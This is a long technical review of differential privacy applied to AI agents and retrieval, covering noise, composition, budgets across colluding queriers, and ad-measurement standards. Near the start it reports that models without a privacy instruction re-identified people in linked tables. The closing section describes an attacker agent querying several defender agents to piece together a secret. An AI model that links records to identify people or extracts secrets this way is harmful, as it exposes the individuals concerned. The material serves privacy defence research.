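Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers could test a dataset with agents before publishing it. This seems better than guessing what an outsider might know, because the agent may find routes that the owner never thought of. But a failed attack shows only that one model, with one set of instructions and the web as it was that day, didn't succeed.

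The owner can also tell its own agents not to identify people. Ko and colleagues tested this on pairs of small invented tables with exactly one person in common. Without a privacy instruction, Claude 4.5 linked that person in 46 of 60 cases even when the user asked only for ordinary analysis, and in 98% of cases when the user named a target. With the instruction, the 98% fell to 3%, but the model's score for completing the task fell from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5's score fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.82, while its linkage rate dropped from 85% to 2%. The instruction may be worth giving to the bank's own agents, but it has no effect when a customer, employer or rival gives their answers to a different model.

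A list can still block the deductions that the owner has thought of, such as inferring a salary from a start date, but the owner can't rely on it to promise that nobody will learn the secret some other way. For that, the owner needs a guarantee that holds whatever the querier already knows, which differential privacy offers.

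## What does differential privacy promise, and which agent tasks can use it?

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017, updating their 2006 paper) defines differential privacy as the requirement that any answer be almost equally likely whether or not the database contains one additional person's record.

### The definition

Two such databases are neighbours. Let *M* be the program that answers queries, including any random noise it adds. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours *D* and *D*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs:

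Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

This means that one person's record can't make any output more than e^ε times as likely as it would have been without that record. The two databases can swap places in the formula, so the record can't make an output less likely by more than the same factor either. ε is called the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, at ε = 1 it is 2.72, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. The mathematics doesn't determine the right value, so the owner has to choose one. Many practical systems use a looser version with a second number, δ, which is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails.

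An exact count never satisfies the definition. Suppose 41 customers have debt counselling appointments and Ruth Osei is one of them. The program outputs 41 with probability one if her record is included and with probability zero if it is removed. The definition requires these two probabilities to be within a finite factor of each other, so the program has to add randomness.

### A noisy count

For a count, it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. With ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the probability density of a noise value *x* is:

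¼ × e^(−|*x*|/2)

Suppose the bank publishes 43. If the true count is 41, the noise was 2, which has a density of about 0.092. If the true count is 40, because Osei isn't on the list, the noise was 3, which has a density of about 0.056. The first density is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the second. The ratio is the same for every output above 41, the inverse for every output below 40, and closer to 1 for outputs in between, so it always stays within the limit.

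The published figure is still useful because it is within 6 of the true figure 95% of the time. The noise doesn't grow with the database, so a bank with a million customers would add the same amount.

A total needs more noise than a count because one person can change it by more than 1. The largest change that one record can cause is the query's sensitivity, and the scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. If nobody in the payroll that Denning and colleagues invented can earn more than $25K, the scale at ε = 0.5 is $50K. With that much noise, the women's total of $90K is nearly useless, and so is any attempt to find Dodd's salary by subtraction. At the same ε, an employer with 10,000 staff, a salary cap of $200,000 and a payroll of $500 million would add noise with a scale of $400,000, which is less than 0.1% of the total.

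### Whatever the querier knows

Suppose a reader knows the other 40 customers on the list and thinks it equally likely that Osei is or isn't the 41st. By Bayes' rule, seeing the published count multiplies the reader's odds by the ratio of that count's probability with Osei on the list to its probability without Osei. This ratio is at most 1.65, so the reader can become at most 62% sure that Osei is on the list. A reader who started at 10% could reach about 15.5%.

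The limit holds even for the few real readers who know that much, and it still holds if a reader learns more later. The owner doesn't have to list what readers might know. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) applies this to the attack on Netflix. If Netflix had released its data through a differentially private program, someone with ratings from the Internet Movie Database could have learned essentially no more about a subscriber in the data than about one who wasn't in it.

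The guarantee also holds after any later processing, a property called post-processing. If a language model reads the noisy count and writes a report, then for any fixed set of random choices by the model, each possible report comes from a particular set of noisy counts. The inequality holds for every set of counts, so it also holds for the report, however well the model reasons and however much it knows about debt, banks or Osei.

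This works only if the model has no other access to the data. Zhang's critical survey of private retrieval, *From One Query to Many* (2026), points out that a program which reads the raw data again is no longer post-processing. If an agent gets the noisy count from one tool and the appointment list from another, the protection no longer holds.

### What no useful release can prevent

In 1977 Dalenius proposed a more ambitious goal, that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that this is impossible in general. Suppose Terry Gross's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use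 the database to work out her height, though the hint was nearly useless without it. This works whether or not Gross is in the database, so removing her record wouldn't help.

Their proof generalises this. Any useful database gives answers that the reader couldn't have predicted, and somebody with access to the data can use those answers as a key to encrypt a secret. They give the reader the encrypted message, which the reader can't decrypt without querying the database. Noise doesn't prevent this, because an error-correcting code lets the reader recover the key from answers that are only approximately right. Dwork and Naor concede that such an adversary is arguably contrived, but the only complete defence is to publish nothing useful.

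Differential privacy therefore limits only what a person's own record adds. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study harms her, though it may also help her if she gives up smoking. It would have reached the same conclusion without her data, so Dwork and Roth don't count this as a leak of the smoker's information.

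That is reasonable for medical research, because banning such inferences would ban the research. It is harder to accept at the bank. Suppose the bank's noisy statistics show that most customers whose salary payments stop ask for debt counselling within three months. An agent that knows Osei has lost her job can predict that she will do the same, and may well be right. Many people would call that an invasion of privacy, but differential privacy does not prevent it.

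Differential privacy doesn't protect secrets about a whole organisation either. If an intelligence agency wants to hide how many people it employs, a published figure that is usually within 6 of the true number still gives the secret away. The same is true of most cases of cardinal aggregation, where the quantity itself is the secret.

### Records that depend on each other

The definition compares databases that differ by one record, but facts about one person often show up in other people's records. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in their 2011 paper "No Free Lunch in Data Privacy" that no method can give useful answers and also keep facts about individuals secret under every possible assumption about how the data arose.

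Suppose Paul Keller lives with nine relatives, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. A reader asks a database how many people at the address are ill, and the database adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to the count. The true count is 0 or 10, so the reader can guess that everyone is ill if the reply is above 5 and that no one is otherwise. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the reader infers Keller's status with 96% accuracy. The reply still satisfies differential privacy, because without Keller's record the true count would be 0 or 9 and the reader could infer his status almost as accurately.

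The owner could protect the household as a group. Dwork and colleagues show that dividing ε by ten gives ten people together the protection that one person had before. The noise then has a scale of 20, and the guess is right only 61% of the time. But the owner has to know whose records depend on whose, and so still needs a list of outside knowledge, though a shorter one.

Agents create similar dependencies when they send related values over several turns. Suppose a user's agent tells an online medical service her height, her weight and her body mass index, with fresh noise on each. The index is calculated from the other two, so it gives the service a second look at both. In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) show that some formulas make this much worse than it sounds. If a value lies between 1 and 100 and the agent also sends its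 reciprocal, separate noise on the reciprocal can leave pairs of values about 100 times easier to distinguish than ε suggests. (They use metric differential privacy, a variant that hides a value among nearby values.)

Their remedy, RootGuard, adds noise once to each basic value, stores the noisy values and calculates everything else from them. By the post-processing property, later requests reveal nothing more. They tested this on eight diagnostic formulas with data from a US health survey. When an attacker who knew population statistics requested the same value 16 times instead of once, the attacker's error fell from 10.2% to 3.2% if each answer had fresh noise, but didn't change if the answers came from stored values.

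RootGuard also made the medical results more accurate than fresh noise did. At ε = 0.1 and with a moderate number of requests, its error was 7.8%, compared with 20.3%. Part of this gain comes from how each method divides the privacy allowance. RootGuard can spread the allowance for all the turns over a few basic values, while fresh noise gives each reply only one turn's share.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, found the same pattern for business secrets. They simulated small firms that repeatedly ask a cloud language model about the same prices and costs, and disguise the figures each time. One disguise replaced the numbers with random ones in the same order. From a single prompt, an attacker who knew typical figures for the industry estimated 25.0% of profit margins to within five percentage points, not much better than guessing. After 16 prompts with a new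 disguise each time, this rose to 59.4%, because each new disguise gives the attacker another independent clue. Reusing one disguise removed most of this increase. Replacing numbers this way has no formal privacy guarantee, but a tool based on metric differential privacy also leaked significantly more over 16 prompts at ε = 0.5 and above.

### Counts, trends and training

Differential privacy suits tasks where no single person affects the result much. The bank's agents could use it to report how many customers seek debt advice at each branch, or whether the number is rising. NIST notes that large technology companies have deployed it successfully, but warns that a lack of standards makes vendors' claims hard to judge. Differential privacy can also be used when training a model. The usual method adds noise to each update so that no single record affects the model much, but this requires a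 lot of computation.

Counting gets harder when the data is text. In *PIMENTO*, Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) consider a hospital researcher who asks how many patients got worse after starting a new HIV drug, when the evidence is scattered across doctors' notes. Their system starts from a database that other software has extracted from the notes. A language model translates the question into a database query, and the system adds noise to the count.

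Queries that answer the same question can need different amounts of noise. To count the patients who got a drug from a cardiologist, the system could go through a table of prescriptions or through tables of visits and orders. If one record can affect hundreds of results by the first route and only a few by the second, the second needs far less noise. Which route is better depends on the private data, so the system has to make this choice privately too. In tests, PIMENTO found a correct query with the least possible noise in 75.3% of cases, up to 45 percentage points more than the alternatives. In the other quarter or so, an agent would get a noisier or incorrect query.

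PIMENTO can also apply rules about who may ask which questions. A researcher on an approved HIV study may ask the question above, but a budget analyst may not. Noise alone doesn't control who may ask, and some tasks need such rules but no noise.

### Looking up one customer

Suppose a receptionist asks agent B whether Osei has an appointment for debt counselling, and agent B must answer with differential privacy. Her record is either in the appointment table or not, and we want the answer to be right with probability *p* in both cases. If she is in the table, agent B says yes with probability *p*. If she isn't, it wrongly says yes with probability 1 − *p*. The two tables are neighbours, so the definition requires:

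*p* ≤ e^ε × (1 − *p*), and therefore *p* ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1 this is e/(1 + e) = 2.718/3.718, or about 73%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An assistant that is wrong about more than one appointment in four is no use at a reception desk. At ε = 5 the limit rises to 99.3%, but then the receptionist learns almost for certain whether Osei is in debt counselling. Privacy and accuracy conflict directly here because the answer and the secret are the same fact.

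The meaning of ε depends on how a system defines neighbouring databases. Under one definition, neighbours differ by the presence or absence of one person's record; under another, they differ in that record's value. Changing a value amounts to removing one record and adding another, so a program with ε = 1 under the first definition may have ε = 2 under the second, which allows 88% accuracy for a yes/no value. If agent C had to name one of five desks with ε = 1 under the second definition, it could guarantee only a 40% chance of naming the right one.

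Noisy individual answers can still produce a useful total. In randomised response, an old survey technique, each person gives a false answer with a known probability, and the researcher corrects the total for the expected number of false answers. If 10,000 customers each answer truthfully with 73% probability, the corrected total has a standard deviation of about 96 people, or 1% of the customers. If a trusted database adds Laplace noise to the total instead, the standard deviation at ε = 1 is 1.4 people.

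The same limit applies when an agent replies in sentences. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) treats the agent's whole message as the output, so the inequality must hold for every prompt and every set of possible messages. A language model's partly random choice of words doesn't guarantee this. If the model can quote Osei's appointment only when her record is in its prompt, including her record makes that message far more likely.

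For a lookup, then, the bank should check that the person asking is entitled to the answer and, if so, give the exact time. This protects against unauthorized requests but doesn't stop authorized people from combining the answers they receive.

### Private retrieval

Many agent tasks fall between counting records and looking one up. A support agent might read thousands of old conversations to learn how staff usually solve a problem, without needing the details of any one customer's case. Private retrieval is meant to reveal what many documents have in common and withhold what only one contains.

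One method, by Tatsuki Koga and colleagues, divides the retrieved documents into groups, runs the language model once on each group, and chooses the next word by a noisy vote among the outputs. A later version uses this vote only when the outputs don't support the word the model would have chosen without any documents. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead picks out keywords privately, then writes the answer from them as post-processing. Its method consistently beat a model without retrieval at ε = 2 and above. *Private-RAG* (2025) gives each document its own privacy budget and stops using the document when that budget runs out.

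*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SparsePay-RAG, the most accurate of these methods in recent tests. It is designed to consult private documents as seldom as possible. The system sorts documents by public topics and searches only those on relevant topics. The model then predicts each word without using the private documents. If the prediction seems confident, the system keeps the word. Otherwise it consults the documents and uses its privacy budget only for the difference they make to the prediction.

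Sun and colleagues tested four language models on 100 questions from each of three collections. Natural Questions and TriviaQA are general-knowledge tests that use Wikipedia as the source, and their scores are the share of correct answers. ChatDoctor contains medical conversations, and its score measures how closely the reply resembles a doctor's, up to a maximum of 1. OPT is a small, older model that has little built-in knowledge.

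| Method | OPT, Natural Questions | Llama 3.1, Natural Questions | Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1, ChatDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 31% | 79% | 92% | 0.78 |
| Later voting method, ε = 10 | 5% | 12% | 33% | Failed |
| Private-RAG, ε = 1 | 17% | 63% | 90% | 0.78 |
| Private-RAG, ε = 10 | 39% | 78% | 92% | 0.79 |
| SparsePay-RAG, ε = 1 | 40% | 83% | 94% | 0.81 |
| SparsePay-RAG, ε = 10 | 51% | 85% | 94% | 0.82 |
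| Retrieval without privacy | 60% | 85% | 97% | 0.83 |

The excellent-looking results for Llama are weak evidence about private data. Llama already knew most of the answers, so retrieval could add only a few points, and with 100 questions a difference that small could be chance. OPT is probably a better guide, since no model has memorised a bank's own files. For OPT, SparsePay-RAG kept about a third of the benefit of retrieval at ε = 1 and about two thirds at ε = 10. These figures may still be optimistic for a bank, because Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several places and a bank's records may not.

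### Synthetic documents

The owner can also use the whole privacy allowance in advance. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) sorts the private documents into clusters and has a language model write new ones for each cluster. The model chooses each word at random, with probabilities that combine its predictions from many documents, so details from a single document tend to disappear. Agents then search only the new documents. By post-processing, they can ask any number of questions without further privacy loss, and the number doesn't affect accuracy.

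With a total ε of 10, this approach usually did better than a method that used an ε of 10 for each answer. It was weaker on rare topics, a limitation its designers regard as inherent in private retrieval. An agent could use such a collection to learn what advisers usually recommend to people with three credit cards, but it is unlikely to learn what one adviser told Ruth Osei.

### What a reported ε covers

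Zhang found that three of five private retrieval systems mainly used a value near ε = 10, and that none of their papers justified it by the needs of a real deployment. The methods only start to work around that value. At ε = 10, an attacker trying to tell whether a document is in the collection could rank a document that is there above one that isn't with probability up to e^10/(1 + e^10), or 99.995%, compared with 73% at ε = 1.

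Actual attacks do much worse. In two evaluations at ε = 10, they scored between 0.45 and 0.53, where 0.5 is random guessing, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 on unprotected systems. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks and documents tested, and a better attack could succeed without violating the guarantee.

The five systems' guarantees also apply to each document rather than each person. If a patient has twenty records and each has ε = 10, the general rule for groups guarantees only ε = 200 for the patient, which is practically no protection. A hospital could merge each patient's records into one document, but it would have to know which records belong to whom, and the search would have to work with much longer documents.

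Differential privacy also restricts agents that cite their sources. A passage from Osei's file could not appear without her file, so no value of ε allows an agent to show it. Zhang shows that picking the displayed documents at random doesn't solve this, because the probability of showing any identifiable document must still be at most δ. An agent with this guarantee therefore can't show users the original records behind its answer, although they may need those records to check it.

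## What happens to a privacy budget when agents pool their answers?

One noisy count reveals little about Ruth Osei, but agents rarely answer only one question. Suppose agent B reports the number of customers in debt counselling 100 times, adding fresh noise each time with ε = 0.5. Averaging the answers reduces the standard deviation of the error from about 2.8 to about 0.28, so rounding the average gives the exact count more than 90% of the time. A reader who already knows the other 40 names can then tell whether Osei is the 41st.

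The owner therefore has to limit the total loss from all the answers. This limit is the privacy budget, and composition theorems are the rules for calculating how much of it a series of answers uses.

### Adding up the losses

The simplest rule is basic composition. If each of *k* answers is differentially private with parameters ε and δ, then all of them together are differentially private with parameters:

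*k*ε and *k*δ

When δ is zero, this follows from the definition. Each answer can multiply a reader's odds by at most e^ε, so *k* answers can multiply them by at most e^(*k*ε). Agent B's 100 counts have a total ε of 50, which gives practically no protection.

Basic composition assumes that every answer points the same way. In practice, some noisy answers make it look more likely that Osei is on the list and others make it look less likely, so much of the effect cancels. In 2010 Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this to prove advanced composition, in which the total is:

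ε_total = ε × √(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

The main term grows with √*k* instead of *k*, but the owner must accept an extra probability δ′ that the privacy losses from the answers happen to add up to more than the limit. The total failure probability is then *k*δ + δ′. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) also describes later work that found the lowest total that is always safe. The table compares the three totals when each answer has δ = 0 and the owner accepts a failure probability of one in a million, which basic composition doesn't need.

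| Answers | ε of each | Basic total | Advanced total | Lowest safe total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Advanced composition helps most with many very noisy answers. For ten answers, it gives a worse figure than plain addition, and the owner can use the smaller of the two.

### Several conversations at once

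Someone who questions several agents can switch between them, asking agent A something, using the answer to choose a question for agent B, and then going back to A. Cryptographers are careful about this kind of interleaving because some zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a statement without revealing anything else, lose that property when several run at the same time.

Vadhan and Wang showed that interleaving conversations doesn't help a querier learn more from differentially private programs with δ = 0. For two databases that differ only in whether they include Osei's record, they proved that a program with a given ε could generate all its replies from a single noisy bit. That bit indicates whether her record is present, and it is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Five conversations therefore reveal no more than five such bits. The order of the messages makes no difference,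 because the programs could have drawn all five bits before the querier asked anything.

At ε = 1, each bit is correct 73% of the time, and the majority of five bits is correct about 88% of the time. If all five agree, the querier's odds change by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which is the most that basic composition allows.

For programs with δ above zero, Vadhan and Wang could prove only a weaker result. In *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, Lyu (2022) proved the full result for these programs and covered several other versions of differential privacy. An owner can therefore use the ordinary totals for agents that answer questions in any order, provided the agents add noise independently and the data doesn't change in response to the answers.

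### Different customers or different columns

Losses don't always add. Suppose every branch of the bank has its own agent and every customer belongs to exactly one branch. Osei's record can then affect only the answers from her own branch. If every agent has ε = 1, somebody who collects answers from all forty branches still learns no more about her than ε = 1 allows. This is parallel composition, and the total is the largest loss at any one agent:

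ε_total = max(ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_*m*)

Agents A, B and C divide the data by column instead. Each holds something about Osei, so removing her from the bank's records changes all three tables and the losses add:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_*m*

This is awkward for language agents, because organisations tend to give agents different jobs, and different jobs need different columns about the same people.

Dividing data among agents by rows may not fully separate it. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* that parallel composition requires the agents' data to be separate for whatever the owner wants to protect. Different record numbers aren't enough. A customer with accounts at two branches has two record numbers but is one person, so both branches' answers count against her privacy budget.

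A single fact can also spread within one agent's memory. Lin and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that remembers a user's medical restriction. The restriction affects the appointment times the assistant proposes and may reappear in a summary or a revised prompt. If it affects *k* records, the general rule for groups multiplies ε by *k*. Lin and colleagues recommend adding up the privacy loss over everything that one observer can see. This calculation fails if the assistant consults the original memory when it acts, because no noise has been added to that action.

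### Ten accounts, fifty accounts

Colluding accounts that search the same document index are an extreme case because they all see the same data. Burnat showed that a coalition of *k* accounts is equivalent to one analyst who makes all their queries, so composition also gives the coalition's total privacy loss.

The service in this analysis adds fresh Gaussian noise to each document's similarity score and then returns the documents with the highest noisy scores. (It must add the noise before it chooses. If it chose first, the selection itself would reveal the true ranking.) To find out whether a certain document is in the index, every account repeats the same query, and the coalition averages the scores. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so *k* accounts get a signal √*k* times as clear as one account's:

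ε_coalition ≈ √*k* × ε_account

With ε = 1 per account and δ at one in a million, Burnat gives a joint ε of about 3.16 for ten accounts and 7.07 for fifty. Basic composition would give 10 and 50.

These two figures are slightly too low because Burnat's full bound has a second term, *k*ε²/ln(1/δ). This term adds 0.72 for ten accounts and 3.62 for fifty, bringing the totals to about 3.9 and 10.7. A sharper analysis in the same paper reduces the term to a quarter of that, for totals of 3.3 and 8.0. Burnat states the simplified bound for √*k* × ε of at most 1, which covers only a single account when ε = 1. The failure probability also rises, to about 11 in a million for ten accounts and 51 in a million for fifty.

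The √*k* rule also depends on how the service adds its noise. If a provider advertises ε = 1 per account without explaining how it achieves this, the customer can safely assume only the basic total of *k*.

Real attackers would probably learn much less than the bound allows. Burnat measured how often an attack ranks a document that is in the index above one that isn't, where guessing scores 0.5. With ε = 4 per account and direct access to the noisy scores, the attack's success rate rose from 0.531 with one account to 0.638 with twenty. Its advantage over guessing grew by a factor of 4.5, matching the predicted factor of √20. But users normally see only the documents, not the scores. On an index of a million passages, an attack using only the documents scored 0.500 with one account and 0.539 with twenty, even at ε = 16.

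The guarantee covers only the choice of documents. A language model then reads those documents to write its reply, and the reply can reveal more. The provider must also declare the largest coalition of accounts it protects against. To keep the joint ε near 1 against fifty accounts, it would have to give each account an ε of about 0.14. The method allows a provider to declare a maximum of one account, which would make the guarantee worthless against collusion.

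### Separate budgets can fail without collusion

Evidence from online advertising suggests that separate budgets can be unsafe even if the queriers never talk to each other. Advertisers want to know which adverts lead to purchases, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, is drafting a private way to measure this. In W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), each browser records the adverts its user sees, and advertisers receive only noisy totals over many users.

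The method comes from *Cookie Monster* (2024), in which every browser keeps a separate budget for each querier, usually an advertiser. The paper proves that the privacy losses of colluding queriers add up, and can double if they use each other's public data. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written partly by the same researchers, identifies two ways separate budgets can fail even when no querier shares an answer.

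One case arises when new data depends on earlier answers. In a simplified version of their proof, ten queriers each ask, with ε = 1, whether Osei's record is in a database that is otherwise empty. Whenever a noisy answer is above one half, somebody adds a new record to the database. If Osei isn't there, each answer exceeds one half about 30% of the time, so about three new records appear. If she is there, each does so about 70% of the time, and about seven appear. An eleventh querier then asks for the total number of records, also with ε = 1. The total will be around three without Osei and around eight with her, while the noise is typically about 1. The eleventh querier has kept to its budget, but the actual privacy loss from its answer can reach about 4.7.

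This can happen without anyone planning it. Tholoniat and colleagues give the example of a news site that shows an advert for either shoes or hats, depending on the shops' bids, which reflect what each shop learned from earlier totals. At the bank, a noisy count might suggest that more customers at one branch are in difficulty, and the bank might then open more counselling appointments there. When another agent counts those appointments, its answer also contains information from the earlier count.

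The other failure involves a shared limit, which an owner might add as a precaution against collusion. Suppose many queriers make a measurement that uses little of the privacy budget, then follow it up with one that uses much more only if the result is high. If the true value is high, more of them follow up and are more likely to exhaust the shared limit. A newcomer whose question is refused can infer that the value was probably high, much as refusals disclosed salaries in query auditing. Hiding the refusals doesn't solve this. Browsers in the W3C system silently leave out a user's data once the budget has run out, and Tholoniat and colleagues proved that the remaining totals can still leak information.

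In both cases, the extra loss can grow in proportion to the number of queriers. Separate budgets are sound if each querier has a completely separate stream of data and no shared limit ever blocks a question. Tholoniat and colleagues think these conditions almost certainly can't be met in practice. Meeting them seems no more likely for agents in one company, because those agents often write to records that other agents later read.

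Their remedy is a global budget that limits what all queriers learn jointly, so information that one querier passes to another is already part of the total.

### One budget that anyone can drain

A shared budget creates a different danger, because one party can use all of it. Suppose the global budget is 8 and each advertiser may use 1. A malicious site can redirect a visitor through eight web addresses it owns, each posing as a separate advertiser. One visit uses up that browser's budget for the current period, and honest shops then get empty reports. An agent stuck in a loop could accidentally use up the bank's budget too.

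Limiting the number of requests is a poor defence, because most requests use none of the privacy budget. If a user never saw a relevant advert, there is nothing to reveal. Limiting how fast queriers can use up the budget stops a sudden attack but not a slow one.

Tholoniat and colleagues instead start from how honest measurement works. A user sees an advert on one site and later buys something on another, and only then should a report use up any budget. *Big Bird* therefore limits how much of the budget adverts on any one site can use, and how much purchases on any one site can use. It also allows only two or three new sites to become involved after each click. An attacker then needs many web addresses and many real visitors who click, and the visitors are much harder to acquire.

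The test used 30 days of traffic from the advertising company Criteo and measured the typical error in honest advertisers' results. It included an ordinary attacker, who picks addresses at random, and an all-knowing attacker, who can see how much of each quota is left in every browser.

| Design | No attack | Ordinary attacker | All-knowing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets only | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
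| Global budget without quotas | 5.2% | 48% | 48% |
| Global budget with quotas | 5.2% | 5.4% | 28.6% |

Separate budgets fully resist these attacks because they share nothing an attacker could use up, but they lack a sound guarantee. The quotas work well against the more realistic attacker, but they do not protect a shop that has partnered with the attacker, for example by carrying its adverts.

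The W3C draft of September 2026 includes the global budget, a quota for each site that shows adverts, and the limit on new sites after each click. W3C also acknowledges in the draft that the two assumptions behind separate budgets cannot hold in practice. Even so, it treats the separate budgets as the main protection and the global one as a fallback, because a budget that serves many sites has to be large. At ε = 8, one person's data can make a result about 3,000 times as likely.

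Users therefore have two privacy bounds, a small one that depends on false assumptions and a sound one that is too large to reassure anyone. The bank is in a better position because it decides which agents may ask questions. It can set a small global budget and turn some agents away.

### Dividing a budget among analysts

Some data owners trust some analysts more than others and want to give them more accurate answers. *DProvDB* (2023) considers analysts who may not legally share their results. It gives each analyst a separate limit and also caps the total privacy loss in case they all collude anyway. Tholoniat and colleagues list it among the systems that fail to account for leaks through shared limits, so its overall cap is more dependable than its individual limits.

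When several analysts ask the same question, the data owner can keep the privacy losses from adding up. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) gives the example of a patient who trusts the local hospital more than national ones but suspects that the hospitals will exchange data. According to *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026), the joint loss to any coalition should then be no more than the largest budget of any single member.

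One way to achieve this is to add noise in layers. Suppose a manager is allowed to see a count with a noise variance of 4, and a clerk the same count with a variance of 16. If the two sets of noise are independent, the pair can combine their figures into an estimate with a variance of 3.2, which is better than either had alone. The owner can instead produce the clerk's figure by adding further noise with a variance of 12 to the manager's. The clerk's figure then adds no information about the count, so pooling the two is no better than using the manager's alone.

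This works well for forty branch assistants that all ask how many customers are in debt counselling, but it doesn't help with agents A, B and C, because they hold different columns and answer different questions. Other researchers have tried to share one budget so that all analysts get reasonably accurate answers, but Tholoniat and colleagues note that these methods don't guarantee any individual analyst a minimum.

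Analysts may also want privacy from each other. If a fraud investigator's agent uses up much of a shared budget, other agents may infer that an investigation is under way. *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (Hsu, Roth and Ullman, 2012) presents a method in which the answers to one analyst depend very little on what the others ask, even if all the others collude or open several accounts. The method also protects the privacy of the people in the database.

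### A budget for five agents

Suppose the bank now has five agents, each with a list of about 400 customers. The lists cover debt counselling appointments, missed payments, overdrafts, salaries that have stopped, and calls to a hardship line. Ruth Osei is on all five lists if she is in financial trouble, and on none otherwise. Each month, every agent answers ten questions about how many people on its list meet some condition. With ε = 0.1 per answer, the noise has a scale of 10, and a reported count is within about 30 of the true one 95% of the time.

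With separate budgets, each agent gives ten answers at ε = 0.1 each, for a total of 1. A reader who gives even odds that Osei is in trouble can become at most 73% sure from one agent's answers. If the reader pools all fifty answers, the total ε is 5 and the reader could become 99.3% sure. If the privacy guarantee is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the lowest total that can be guaranteed is about 3.2, which still lets the reader become about 96% sure.

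With a global budget of 1, the limit stays at 73% however many agents pool their answers. The bank has to pay for this with fewer answers or more noise:

| Accounting | Answers a month | ε per answer | Error (95% of answers) | Joint ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets of 1 | 50 | 0.1 | Up to 30 | 5 |
| Global budget of 1, fewer answers | 10 | 0.1 | Up to 30 | 1 |
| Global budget of 1, more noise | 50 | 0.02 | Up to 150 | 1 |
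| Global budget of 1, advanced composition | 50 | 0.026 | Up to 115 | 1 |
| Separate budgets of 1, one region per agent | 50 | 0.1 | Up to 30 | 1 |

An error of 150 on a list of 400 makes most counts useless, so the bank would probably prefer ten good answers. The last row shows another way to divide the work. If each agent handled all five lists for one region, and each customer belonged to only one region, parallel composition would allow all fifty answers at the original accuracy. This assumes that one agent's answers don't influence another agent's data.

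The bank also has to decide how much of a global budget each agent may use. If each agent gets a fixed 0.2, none can use up another's share, but an idle agent's share goes unused. If each may use up to 0.4 of the shared total of 1, busy agents get more answers, but three of them can leave nothing for the other two. An agent that is refused may then learn something about the others' results, though the global limit already covers this leak.

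Privacy losses add up even if the budget is renewed every month, as long as the lists still describe the same people. After a year, the joint ε could reach 12 with global budgets and 60 with separate ones. The bank can slow this increase by reusing stored noisy counts, as RootGuard does, until the lists have changed enough to justify new counts.

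## Can an outsider assemble a secret by questioning several agents?

A privacy budget suits counts and totals, but the bank's agents mostly handle lookups, which they must either answer exactly or refuse. Older systems used fixed rules to decide which to do. A language model could in principle judge each question as a careful employee would, by considering what the asker might do with the answer. In 2025, Patil and colleagues tested how well models do this.

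### Agents that know each other's columns

In this set-up, several defender agents hold separate tables, none of which contains the secret. Each agent knows what kind of data the others have, but not the data itself. The attacker can question any agent in plain language, sees only the replies, and may start with some prior knowledge.

In one scenario, the attacker, Alice, wants to know which employees flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. Her own travel notes list the employee numbers for those flights. A second agent has payment methods, a third has names and departments, and a fourth has approvals. If nobody stops her, Alice learns that Jane Smith in marketing used a company voucher and that Manager B approved the trip.

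All 119 of these scenarios are synthetic. Each has a sensitive target and a benign one, such as spotting redundant insurance claims. Both targets require answers from several agents. Without the benign targets, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The attacker is Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model. It receives a correct plan that specifies which agents to ask, written by someone who knows the answer, and turns each step into a question. Patil and colleagues supplied the plan to approximate an upper bound on leakage, since bad planning then can't be the reason a secret stays safe. The bound accounts only for planning, so a stronger model with the same plan might ask better questions or draw better conclusions from the replies.

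### Six defences

In the weakest defence, the agent reasons step by step about the question and its own table, with no warning that any combination is dangerous. The second defence adds a list of the sensitive combinations. The third also adds the asker's earlier questions, which makes it an informal kind of query auditing that relies on a model's judgement instead of algebra.

In the fourth defence, the agent models the asker's intent, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. It reads the whole sequence of questions, writes down what the asker is probably trying to infer, and decides whether the asker seems to be collecting all or most of a dangerous combination. Its instructions stress that it is acceptable for the asker to have only some of the pieces.

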